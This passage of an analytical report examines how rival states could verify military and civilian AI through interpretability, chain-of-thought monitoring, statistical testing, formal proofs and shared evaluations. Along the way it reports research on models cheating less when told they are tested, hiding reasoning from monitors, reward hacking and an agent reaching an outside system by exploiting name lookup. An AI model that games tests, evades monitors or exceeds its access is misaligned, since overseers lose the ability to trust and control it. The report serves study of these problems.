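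Later work extended these doubts to other methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found apparent signs of social emotion. The paper collects comparable results for AI, including some for methods that study a network's internals. In its own test, a simple classifier had some success telling positive film reviews from negative ones using the internal activity of a language model with random weights. The paper also cites a 2024 proof that, for broad classes of model, no attribution method has all the properties people would intuitively want.

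The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and compare the results. This takes few enough resources that a standard could require it. In tests on classifiers of this kind, some false findings disappeared and other effects shrank considerably. A harder problem is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well. American and Chinese engineers could both study one model competently and report different reasons for the same output.

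### Reading the model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers study a network's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an output. Their most convincing evidence comes from changing those numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity that seemed to represent Texas and replaced it with activity for California. The model then answered Sacramento instead of Austin. If they had misread the activity, the swap would probably have failed. But analyzing this single question took a great deal of human effort and relied on a second, more readable network that imitated the first.

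Anthropic has since tried to automate the interpretation of activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training one copy of a model to turn activations into a short English description, and another to reconstruct the activations from that description. Training rewards reconstructions that closely match the original activations. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and the descriptions pointed to cases where the model's activations apparently encoded that it was being tested, though its output didn't mention this. The descriptions also helped to explain why early versions sometimes treated English speakers as Russian. Engineers traced this to training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

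Šekrst and Geld object that a close match between the original and reconstructed activations shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activations. The description may still be wrong about what the activations do, much as a nickname can identify a person without describing him. Anthropic's reconstructions capture roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, but that figure does not measure how many of the English statements are true.

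Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the descriptions more directly, on Alibaba's small open model Qwen3-8B. They gave it tasks such as naming the native language of an essay's writer. It nearly always did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the essay, so the activations contained information that the model did not report when asked. A short extra round of training reduced the many false claims in the descriptions, but none of the improvements helped much with deciding whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that longer training made descriptions better for predicting behaviour but added more unsupported details, which a different training method limited.

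An investigator would mostly want to know what would have made the system behave differently. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Would this change your answer?* by editing prompts and rerunning the models. Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made this error in only one of 30, so the original names had evidently caused the error.

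They then asked a stronger model to predict the results of many such edits, first from the transcript alone and then with the addition of one of three tools for reading activations, including Anthropic's descriptions. None of the tools improved its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but stated the link between them for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The models under study were fairly small, and the same kinds of tool have helped auditors find hidden behaviour that researchers had planted. For ordinary mistakes, though, editing the prompt was much more informative than reading the activations.

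The leading laboratories have lowered their ambitions for explaining models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from reverse-engineering whole models to solving practical problems. Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team has had difficulty fully explaining a model's mechanisms and more success translating activations into text. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such translation, but the team does not think these tools are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

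A tool that cannot fully explain an AI system can still give useful warnings. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies cheating on tasks, and detectors that pick it up in real time.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more hopeful about full explanation. His working hypothesis is that researchers gave up on individual neurons too soon. He reports that ordinary design improvements raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in the last layer of one early image network from almost none to at least 99%. If he is right about the largest language models too, a standard could eventually require much fuller explanations, and armed forces would find it easier to match their testing to how interpretable a system is, as the CNAS group advises. Engineers would still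 have to show how the neurons combined to produce a particular decision.

### The model's own written reasoning

Many models write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. This is the easiest kind of explanation to read. To test whether it is true, researchers add a hint to the prompt, such as a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question. If the model switches to that answer, the hint evidently influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

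In 2025, Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, acknowledged in their reasoning that a hint had influenced them. For some types of hint, they did so as little as 25% of the time, according to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026). A follow-up in 2026 covered 12 models with public weights and six types of hint. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers. Keywords are a crude measure, since a model can mention a hint without admitting that it mattered, but the gap is large. A standard would have to specify whether the reasoning or the final answer counts as the explanation.

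The percentages determine how much a reader can infer when the text doesn't mention a hint. Suppose hints caused half of a set of wrong answers, and the text never attributes an answer to a hint that had no effect. If the text identifies the hint in 87.5% of the answers that hints caused, an answer with no hint identified still has an 11% chance of being due to one. At 28.6%, the chance is 42%, not much lower than the 50% chance before anyone read the text.

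*Lie to Me* (2026) describes other experiments in which researchers cut short a model's written reasoning, insert mistakes into it or reword it. If the answer stays the same despite a serious mistake, the model probably did not depend on the written reasoning. How faithfully that reasoning reflects the way the model reached its answer varies with the model and the task. Models trained to reason have been substantially more faithful than others in tests with one kind of hint. Some models reach an answer early and then keep producing reasoning that no longer affects it.

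Even when a model's written reasoning is unreliable, it can expose a plan to misbehave. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said monitoring this reasoning would probably have caught the attack on Hugging Face, had the monitor been running. Researchers from competing laboratories had made the general case for monitoring a year earlier in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which called the written reasoning a unique but fragile opportunity and recommended that developers consider how their decisions would affect it. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote that paper and that it asked developers to report on the matter.

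In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed "a substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, compared with earlier models, and released it anyway. The joint paper may have encouraged the disclosure, but it did not prevent the decline.

The decline extends beyond OpenAI. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. Testers at the British government's AI Security Institute report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* offered some reassurance, because a model that cannot control its reasoning text would struggle to hide anything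 in it. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had found that reinforcement learning can increase this control, and predicted that more capable models would be harder to monitor.

Davies and Bearman point out that each company may hesitate to pay for readable reasoning unless its competitors do too, which resembles the game in which assurance is enough. They want developers to report five things:

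- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and the relevant details of the model's design;
- how easily a person can read the reasoning;
- how well it matches what actually drove the answer;
- how much harmful behaviour a monitor misses;
- how much better a monitor performs with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone.

None of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports all five, but at least one of them has reported each, so the list is feasible. Davies and Bearman leave the choice of test to the developer, to allow for better methods and make the scores harder to game. But two companies could then publish the same score from quite different tests, so a common standard would have to specify at least one test that every developer runs.

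### What the rules ask for

American law is strictest about explanations in narrow fields. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons on request, and the official commentary on the Act's implementing regulation says these must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand and that shows the system's status, but it does not require an account of how a neural network reached its output.

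The National Institute of Standards and Technology covers AI more generally, but its guidance is voluntary. Under its *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a system should give reasons, people should understand them, the reasons should correctly reflect how the system produced its output, and the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for. Unlike many other texts, the principles separate an explanation's usefulness from its truth, but they set no minimum score for either.

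China gives individuals a broader right. Under its Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, people can demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects their interests, and can refuse it if it was made by automated means alone. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms oblige services to tell users the algorithm's basic principles, purpose and main workings, but only encourage them to make it more explainable. The *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), from a Chinese standards committee, goes further by calling for clear explanations of a system's internal structure and reasoning that accurately reflect how it produces results. Teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have found explanations of roughly this kind very difficult to produce.

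The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issue joint standards that either country could adopt. ISO/IEC 22989, from 2022, defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. The definition does not include a way to check that the factors a system gives are the real ones. ISO/IEC TS 6254, from 2025, describes methods of explanation and the aims they can serve for different people, and leaves the choice of method to the user.

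Xiao Junyong, a law professor in Beijing, writes in *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation* (2026) that China and the United States have broadly aligned legal aims, and he wants algorithms to be explainable. The two countries' aims do align on explanation, since both require some companies to give reasons to the people they affect. But Siddiqui and colleagues found only moderate overlap on the subject, and the vocabulary differs even within the United States. The National Institute of Standards and Technology uses "interpretability" for the meaning of an output in its context, while most researchers use it for the study of a model's internals.

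### Requirements that a rival could test

An explanation is easiest to test when it names a change that would have altered the output. A tester makes the change and runs the system again. A standard could borrow the rules used by Karvonen and colleagues, who run a model 30 times on each version of a prompt. They accept the explanation if the behaviour becomes at least 50 percentage points more or less frequent, and reject it if the difference is 15 points or less. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, costs about $1 to $2. A navy might claim that the boat turned because a freighter was approaching fast. Engineers could replay the encounter in simulation with a slower freighter and see whether the boat still turned.

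A rival could check explanations this way for any product it can buy or download. Americans could check those of Moonshot's open models, and Chinese testers could check those of any American chatbot they can use. Neither side could do this with the other's patrol boats, so two navies could share the procedure, but each would have to run it on its own systems. They should keep the altered encounters realistic, because a dishonest developer could build a boat that detects a replay, as Slack's classifier detected artificial cases.

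Other requirements need more access, or cannot be tested at all:

| Requirement | What a rival would need to test it |
|---|---|
| Name a change that would have altered the output | Permission to run the system |
| Use an explanation method that can tell a trained network from a random one | Any open model |
| Publish attribution scores | The system, the settings and the background data |
| Identify the internal activity behind an output | The weights, and better methods than exist now |
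| Keep written reasoning readable and true | The raw reasoning, and permission to run the system |
| Describe the system's logic in general terms | No test would settle it |

Davies and Bearman accept that developers can legitimately withhold a model's raw written reasoning, because competitors could use it to train their own models and it sometimes contains dangerous information. They would show it only to qualified third parties, so a rival would see the score but not the text it is based on. Requiring a score could also do harm if it leads developers to penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, because the model may learn to leave them out and behave just as badly.

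Requiring a general description of a system's logic would mostly produce paperwork. A navy could comply with a long, accurate account of its boat's network, training data and design process, and the investigators would still not know why the boat turned.

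## What testing and formal proof can establish

Investigators who cannot find out why one boat turned may still want to know how often boats of its kind turn wrongly. Suppose the two navies adopt the same verification and validation process, and one announces that its boat has passed. Even if the announcement is honest, the other navy can conclude only what the checks in that process support.

| Step | What the navy does | What a pass adds |
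|---|---|---|
| Specify | Writes the boat's duties as rules a computer can check, and sets an acceptable failure rate | The results have a fixed meaning |
| Define operating conditions | Lists the traffic, sea states, visibility and jamming the boat must cope with | The limits within which the results hold |
| Test components | Runs the controller, radar software and radio link separately | Each part meets its own specification |
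| Test the whole system with its users | Holds sea trials with the real operators, including lost links and false alarms | Boat and operators together do the job in those conditions |
| Monitor after release | Records encounters and near misses in service | The boat fails about as often at sea as it did in trials |
| Retest after change | Repeats the trials after new software, new sensors or a move to new waters | The results describe the boat now in use |

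A navy can pass any system if it chooses the acceptable failure rate after seeing the test results, so it has to set the rate beforehand. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, gives the same advice in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), a memo on how American defence and intelligence agencies should test AI. The memo recommends writing acceptable failure rates into contracts for prototypes. It also recommends starting realistic trials with low stakes and unclassified information, raising the stakes gradually, and sending a system back to the laboratory if it behaves worryingly.

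CNAS published 22 practices, drawn up by experts, that cover most of these steps. The experts also wanted states to follow the precautionary principle, which favours caution and review before use, until those states have more experience with military AI.

Testing components separately leaves much uncertainty about how often they fail together. The boat might have two safeguards against collision, an automatic stop and a remote operator, each of which fails in 1% of emergencies. If the failures were independent, both would fail together in 0.01% of emergencies. But one power fault could disable the stop and the radio link at once, so the true figure could be anything from zero to 1%. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, uses the full range unless there is evidence that the safeguards fail independently.

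### Counting trials without a failure

When failures are rare, a test often ends without one. If a boat fails in a fraction p of encounters, its chance of completing n independent encounters without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers look for the p at which this chance drops to 5%, because a boat with a higher failure rate would very probably have failed at least once. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. So np is about 3, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

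| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time for one boat at an hour per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Just over a day |
| 1% | 299 | 12 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 125 days |
| One in a million | About 3 million | 342 years |

If the boat fails once in 3,000 encounters, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.16%. If engineers then change the software to fix the fault, they have to start counting again, because the earlier encounters tested different software.

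The bound differs from the chance that the next trial will fail, though the two are easy to confuse. In an example from *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), ten trials without a failure are consistent with failure rates of up to 26%. Someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would put the chance of a failure on the eleventh trial at only 8.3%. Even a low failure rate can create a high risk over many actions. At 0.5%, 1,000 actions would produce five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one.

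A rival also needs to know how many times the navy ran the test. A boat that fails in 0.1% of encounters has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure. If the navy runs the test 20 times and reports only the best result, the chance that it can report a run with no failures rises to 64%. A common standard could prevent this by requiring navies to register each test before they run it, if the other side could trust the register.

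A clean test result should reassure a rival less when the failure it fears is rarer. Kaur considers a model that gives no harmful responses to 520 harmful requests, the number in one well-known chatbot benchmark. A reader who had thought the model equally likely to respond harmfully to 1% or 0.5% of such requests should now put the chance of the higher rate at about 7%. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers that chance only from 50% to 44%. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the lower rate is half that, even 100,000 requests without a harmful response would not halve the odds of the higher rate. Kaur concludes that benchmarks can certify a model against common harms but that rare catastrophes call for other evidence.

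### When the bound lapses

The 3/n bound holds only for independent trials drawn from the conditions of actual use. If the software always responds the same way, replaying one encounter 3,000 times amounts to one trial.

Changes in operating conditions cause more trouble. If 30 of the 3,000 clean encounters took place in fog, the overall bound is 0.1%, but the bound for fog alone is 9.5%, because it rests on only those 30 trials. If the navy then moves the boat to a strait with constant fog, the 9.5% bound applies. If none of the trials involved ice, they set no bound for icy waters.

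Supervision may also change between testing and use. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that trials under human review bound the failure rate with review, while the operator wants to know the rate without it. If a boat completed its trials with a safety crew aboard, its clean record may be partly due to the crew.

The bound does not hold when an opponent chooses the inputs. Even if the boat fails in only one encounter in a million, an enemy who discovers that encounter can stage it every day. In the study by Müller and colleagues, hostile encounters more than halved their controller's compliance.

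Red teams search for such weaknesses, and their failure to find any can be strong evidence of safety. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a red team would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it fails to break a system, the odds that the system is safe rise by a factor of nine, as much as they would after about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts for a harm rate of 0.1%. If the team would instead break 85% of safe systems, its failure raises the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Two navies would therefore learn more from a red team's result if they also knew how often the team broke systems already known to be safe or unsafe.

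Simulation can avoid the 342 years because a computer can run millions of encounters quickly, but the bound then applies to simulated failures. Some developers train simulators, called world models, on video and other data from real environments. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) notes that this moves the burden of checking to the learned simulator, which somebody has to compare with reality.

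### Proofs about neural networks

A formal proof covers every input in a stated range, including those an attacker would choose. Engineers usually want to prove that changing an input by no more than a small set amount cannot alter the network's answer, or that the network's output always stays within certain bounds.

For example, a ship's steering network might have two neurons and one input, x, between 0 and 1, representing another vessel's bearing. One neuron outputs the larger of 0 and 2x − 1, and the other the larger of 0 and 1 − 2x. Their sum is the rudder command, which must never exceed 1.5. Each neuron can reach 1, so a quick upper bound on the sum is 2, which is too high to prove that the command stays within the limit. A verification program can then split the range at x = 0.5. In each half, one neuron is always zero and the other cannot exceed 1, which proves that the command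 never exceeds 1 and so stays within the limit.

The most successful tools combine quick bounds with splitting in this way. Each neuron that can be either on or off may double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, though good bounds eliminate most of them.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how well current tools do. The networks in the contest have between about 100 and 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts:

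| Network | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Turn advice obeys set rules over ranges of five inputs |
| Simplified vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | An image keeps its label if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 |
| Classifier for small images | 3.6 million | An image keeps its label under small changes |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | An image keeps its label when between one pixel and all of them change slightly |

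The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A tool that two researchers built in two months using Anthropic's coding agent came second, with 3,108. The 2025 edition used the same standard file formats (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The largest network in the contest is still VGG16, which has been a test case since 2022.

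Most of the image proofs concern small changes to one particular picture. A navy could prove that its boat's camera software recognises 10,000 photographs of fishing boats despite slight changes in brightness, but the proofs would not cover any new photograph. Not every correct answer can be proved robust, either. One classifier trained specifically to be provable labelled 57% of its test images correctly, but the best tool could prove only 35% safe against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel.

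Large language models are far beyond this range, since the biggest open ones have a trillion parameters or more. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) describes their opacity as a fundamental challenge for certification. The contest includes a language task, but its proofs cover only a network of about 4,000 parameters, which classifies sentences after a larger model has turned them into numbers.

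Verification tools have bugs too. The contest's organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the tool in fourth place, and one from the winner. The contest includes some problems with known answers, and others with planted faults that ordinary searches tend to miss. Two navies could use such problems to check each other's tools before relying on the tools' proofs. They could also use the contest's common format for specifications to exchange the rules to be proved without exchanging the networks.

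Even a correct proof can concern the wrong rule. In one of Jose and colleagues' crowded encounters, three of the four ship's officers preferred a manoeuvre that a boat proven never to break a collision rule could not make. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* argues more generally that a proof settles only what lies within its formal boundary. Validation is still needed to check whether the rule suits the strait and whether the radar shows what is really there.

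Writing the formal rules is hard. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translation from plain language usually produces well-formed rules, but they often have the wrong meaning. A proof based on such a rule gives false assurance. The survey also describes a study in which blocking most of an agent's unsafe actions did not reliably lead it to complete its task safely.

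Proofs may be more useful for the software around a model than for the model itself. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests proving that an agent can reach only approved systems and that sensitive processes stay isolated, and predicts that AI coding agents will make such proofs easier to produce. These proofs don't require explaining how the model works, but they do depend on a complete specification. A proof of isolation would have stopped the OpenAI agent that reached an outside chatbot in September 2026 only if the specification had covered the name-lookup system that the agent exploited.

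### Models that recognise a test

A clean test record is good evidence only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use, but a proof about a network holds even if the network can distinguish the two.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected records of 413 test sessions and 333 real ones, and asked 12 language models to tell them apart. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test session as more test-like than a random real session, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of six models also differed between test prompts and real ones.

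Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results show what the models can do, not whether they do it unprompted. Evidence on whether models act on this ability is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested two Claude models on a task designed to tempt them to cheat. With one added line saying that the task was part of a benchmark, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and tested one line on one task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

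In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, internal signs of test awareness were linked to a concrete choice the model made. The figure was 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not say how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

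*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that remarked on being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. But Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being tested and did not always say so. One outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

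Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if the model can tell it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises a fraction d of the trials as tests and never fails in those. Then n trials without a failure bound its failure rate in real use at about 3/[n(1 − d)], if the remaining trials resemble real use. With 3,000 such trials, the bound is 0.1% if the model recognises none of them, 0.5% if it recognises 80%, and about 10% if it recognises 99%. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound, and more trials of the same kind would not help.

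A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. Li and colleagues mention that a model may misbehave because it thinks a simulation has no consequences. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) proposes that some apparent scheming in tests comes from models acting as they think researchers expect. A rival who sees a failed test should therefore also ask whether the model misbehaved because it thought it was being tested.

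Disguising a test is difficult. The sycophancy study found that telling models they were talking to real users did not convince them, while prompts in the style of AI researchers made them 13% to 27% more likely to suspect a test. Some suspicion may be unavoidable. Britain's AI Security Institute notes in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that many of the risks it studies arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform, so a model may reasonably suspect that such a task is a test. This is a particular problem for military systems, because a model that has seen missile attacks only in exercises has good reason to treat a real one as an exercise.

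Some researchers have adjusted a model's internal activity so that it behaves in tests as it does with real users. A developer could do this to its own model, but a rival without access to the model's internals could not. Li and colleagues recommend that developers report test results together with how easily models recognise the test, and a common standard could require this. A rival should then give a clean result less weight if the model recognised nearly every trial as a test. Monitoring after release also becomes more important because it records what the model does in real use.

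### The Minab school strike

Human operators can also tell a drill from a war, and they may work differently under pressure. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US missile hit a school in Minab. It killed an estimated 120 children, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. American forces were planning strikes with Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines intelligence and targeting. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before.

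The Pentagon's findings are known only through the press. China's state broadcaster CCTV (2026), in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭*, relayed American reports that investigators blamed the strike on an Iranian primary school on flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI. The site had once been military, but by 2018 commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding defects in the intelligence.

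Accounts differ on how much AI was to blame. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people and explained that reviewers with old information would have had little reason to doubt the target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a later Bloomberg investigation that also listed staffing cuts among the causes, so the evidence does not fully support its headline. The Decoder reports that Maven included Anthropic's Claude. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

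The Pentagon began investigating the Iran school strike in March and interviewed service members involved in it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

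If the press reports are right, every component could have passed its own test. Maven could have displayed the stored data correctly, the database could have returned its contents accurately, and the analyst did notice the change. The fault lay in the connections between them, and in the staff's belief that the software was checking for old data. A specification for the whole system would have needed to assign responsibility for that check. The reports do not describe how the military had tested Maven with its staff, so it is unclear whether a better trial would have prevented the strike.

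Testers could run such a trial by hiding 300 former military sites that are now schools or clinics in a long list of practice targets, then having the usual staff work through the list at wartime speed. If the staff caught all 300, the chance of missing such a site would be below about 1%, provided that the planted sites resembled real ones and the staff could not tell they were planted. The result would hold only at the trial's pace, so a force that passed at 100 targets a day would have to repeat the trial before striking 1,000 a day.

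## Whether separate testers reach the same result

Even if a rival navy could download an uncrewed boat's software and run it through the same 3,000 encounters, it might report a different failure rate. It might simulate the waves differently, stop long encounters early or count near misses as failures. A common standard is useful only if it leaves two honest testers little room to differ. Otherwise neither side can tell whether a different result comes from the other's test methods or from a false report.

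Governments have tried this out with language models. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists the ten initial members of a network of government AI safety institutes: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Members have since tested models together several times:

| Date | Who took part | What they tested |
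|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | One open model on school mathematics, reading comprehension and questions in 14 languages |
| Early 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea, Britain | How two open models handle harmful requests in ten languages |
| July 2025 | The same nine | AI agents, for fraud and data leaks in nine languages and for hacking ability |
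| June 2026 | Singapore, South Korea | Three agents handling private data in everyday tasks |

No Chinese institute is listed among the participants, and an American one is listed only for the first exercise. Australians marked the Mandarin answers in early 2025. All these testers came from friendly governments that wanted to agree, so testers from rival nations should expect at least as much disagreement.

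### One model, three scores

The first exercise used Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, but the model scored 96.4% in the American test and 89.9% in the Singaporean one. It scored 94.8% in the British test.

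The teams then shared their code and logs and found two causes. They had set different limits on the length of the model's answers, and too low a limit can cut off the reasoning before the model reaches a result. Their programs also extracted the final answer in different ways, so one program could miss a correct answer that another found. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The British and American scores still differed by 1.6 percentage points, more than either team's stated margin of error.

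The teams looked for faults because their scores differed. If Singapore had tested alone, it might well have published 89.9%, and a suspicious rival might have accused it of dishonesty.

A second test produced a wider gap that no correction could remove. It measured reading comprehension, including whether the model recognises when the text does not contain the answer. The American team scored the model at 82.7, the Singaporean team at 77.5 and the British team at 73.3. The American team had spent extra time refining its instructions and had asked the model to reason before answering, while the other two gave it basic instructions. All three scores are legitimate, but the American score is closer to the best the model can do, and the British score is closer to what a casual user might get.

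A tester who wants a rival's model to look weak can put little effort into the instructions and lower its score by nearly ten points without falsifying anything. A common standard therefore has to specify how hard testers must try. When testing for dangerous abilities, they should probably try as hard as they can, because an attacker will do the same.

### Translating and marking

Someone has to judge whether a reply to a harmful request is acceptable, whereas school mathematics problems have right answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise of early 2025, in which the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, copyright, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Singapore ran the models, and another language model judged the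 replies before native speakers did.

Translation changed the test. An English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which sounds innocent. Models also behave differently from one language to another. In Japan's tests, one kind of trick worked on one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Across the whole exercise, over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from differences in what the models wrote rather than in how people marked it. An American testing in English and a Chinese tester using Mandarin could therefore get different results for the same model and both be right.

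The judge model disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of Japanese replies, 15.0% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. Most often, they disagreed because the judge accepted a reply for its opening warning, even though the reply then gave harmful information. On one set of 400 Japanese replies, the human markers accepted 80% and the judge accepted 90%, so two countries could report different results for the same replies if one used human markers and the other used the judge model.

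High overall agreement can hide this problem. For the second model, the judge and the humans agreed on about 95% of 400 Japanese replies, but only because most replies were plainly acceptable. The judge accepted 19 of the 30 replies that the humans rejected. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The humans accepted 92.5% of the replies and the judge 97.25%, so two markers accepting replies at random at those rates would agree about 90.2% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.9525 − 0.9016)/(1 − 0.9016), or about 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

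The earlier disagreement rate may be too low, because the human markers could see the judge's verdicts. In the next exercise, the organisers kept the verdicts separate from the marking sheets. Humans then disagreed with one judge in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and with a second judge in 23% to 41%. The tasks were also harder to mark, so the change in procedure explains at most part of the increase.

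### Agents and their surroundings

The next exercise tested agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. An agent's score depends on its tools and simulated surroundings as well as on the model. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results when British, European and Australian testers varied the set-up of two open models, E and F, on hacking puzzles. The American government institute was not listed as a participant, but one of the two puzzle sets was a version it had written.

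Most of the changes made little difference. Doubling the limit on how much text the agent could process and produce, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, helped it solve almost no extra puzzles. Rewording the instructions had no significant effect. Neither did removing a single tool, because the agents usually found another way to do the task.

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. On the easier puzzle set, raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 led Model E to try more than twice as many different commands but cut its average score by about 39%. Model F hardly changed, perhaps because its other settings limited it to more likely words. A standard that set one temperature for every model could therefore favour one developer's product. Seah and colleagues suggest testing several temperatures on a few tasks first, then using the best one for each model.

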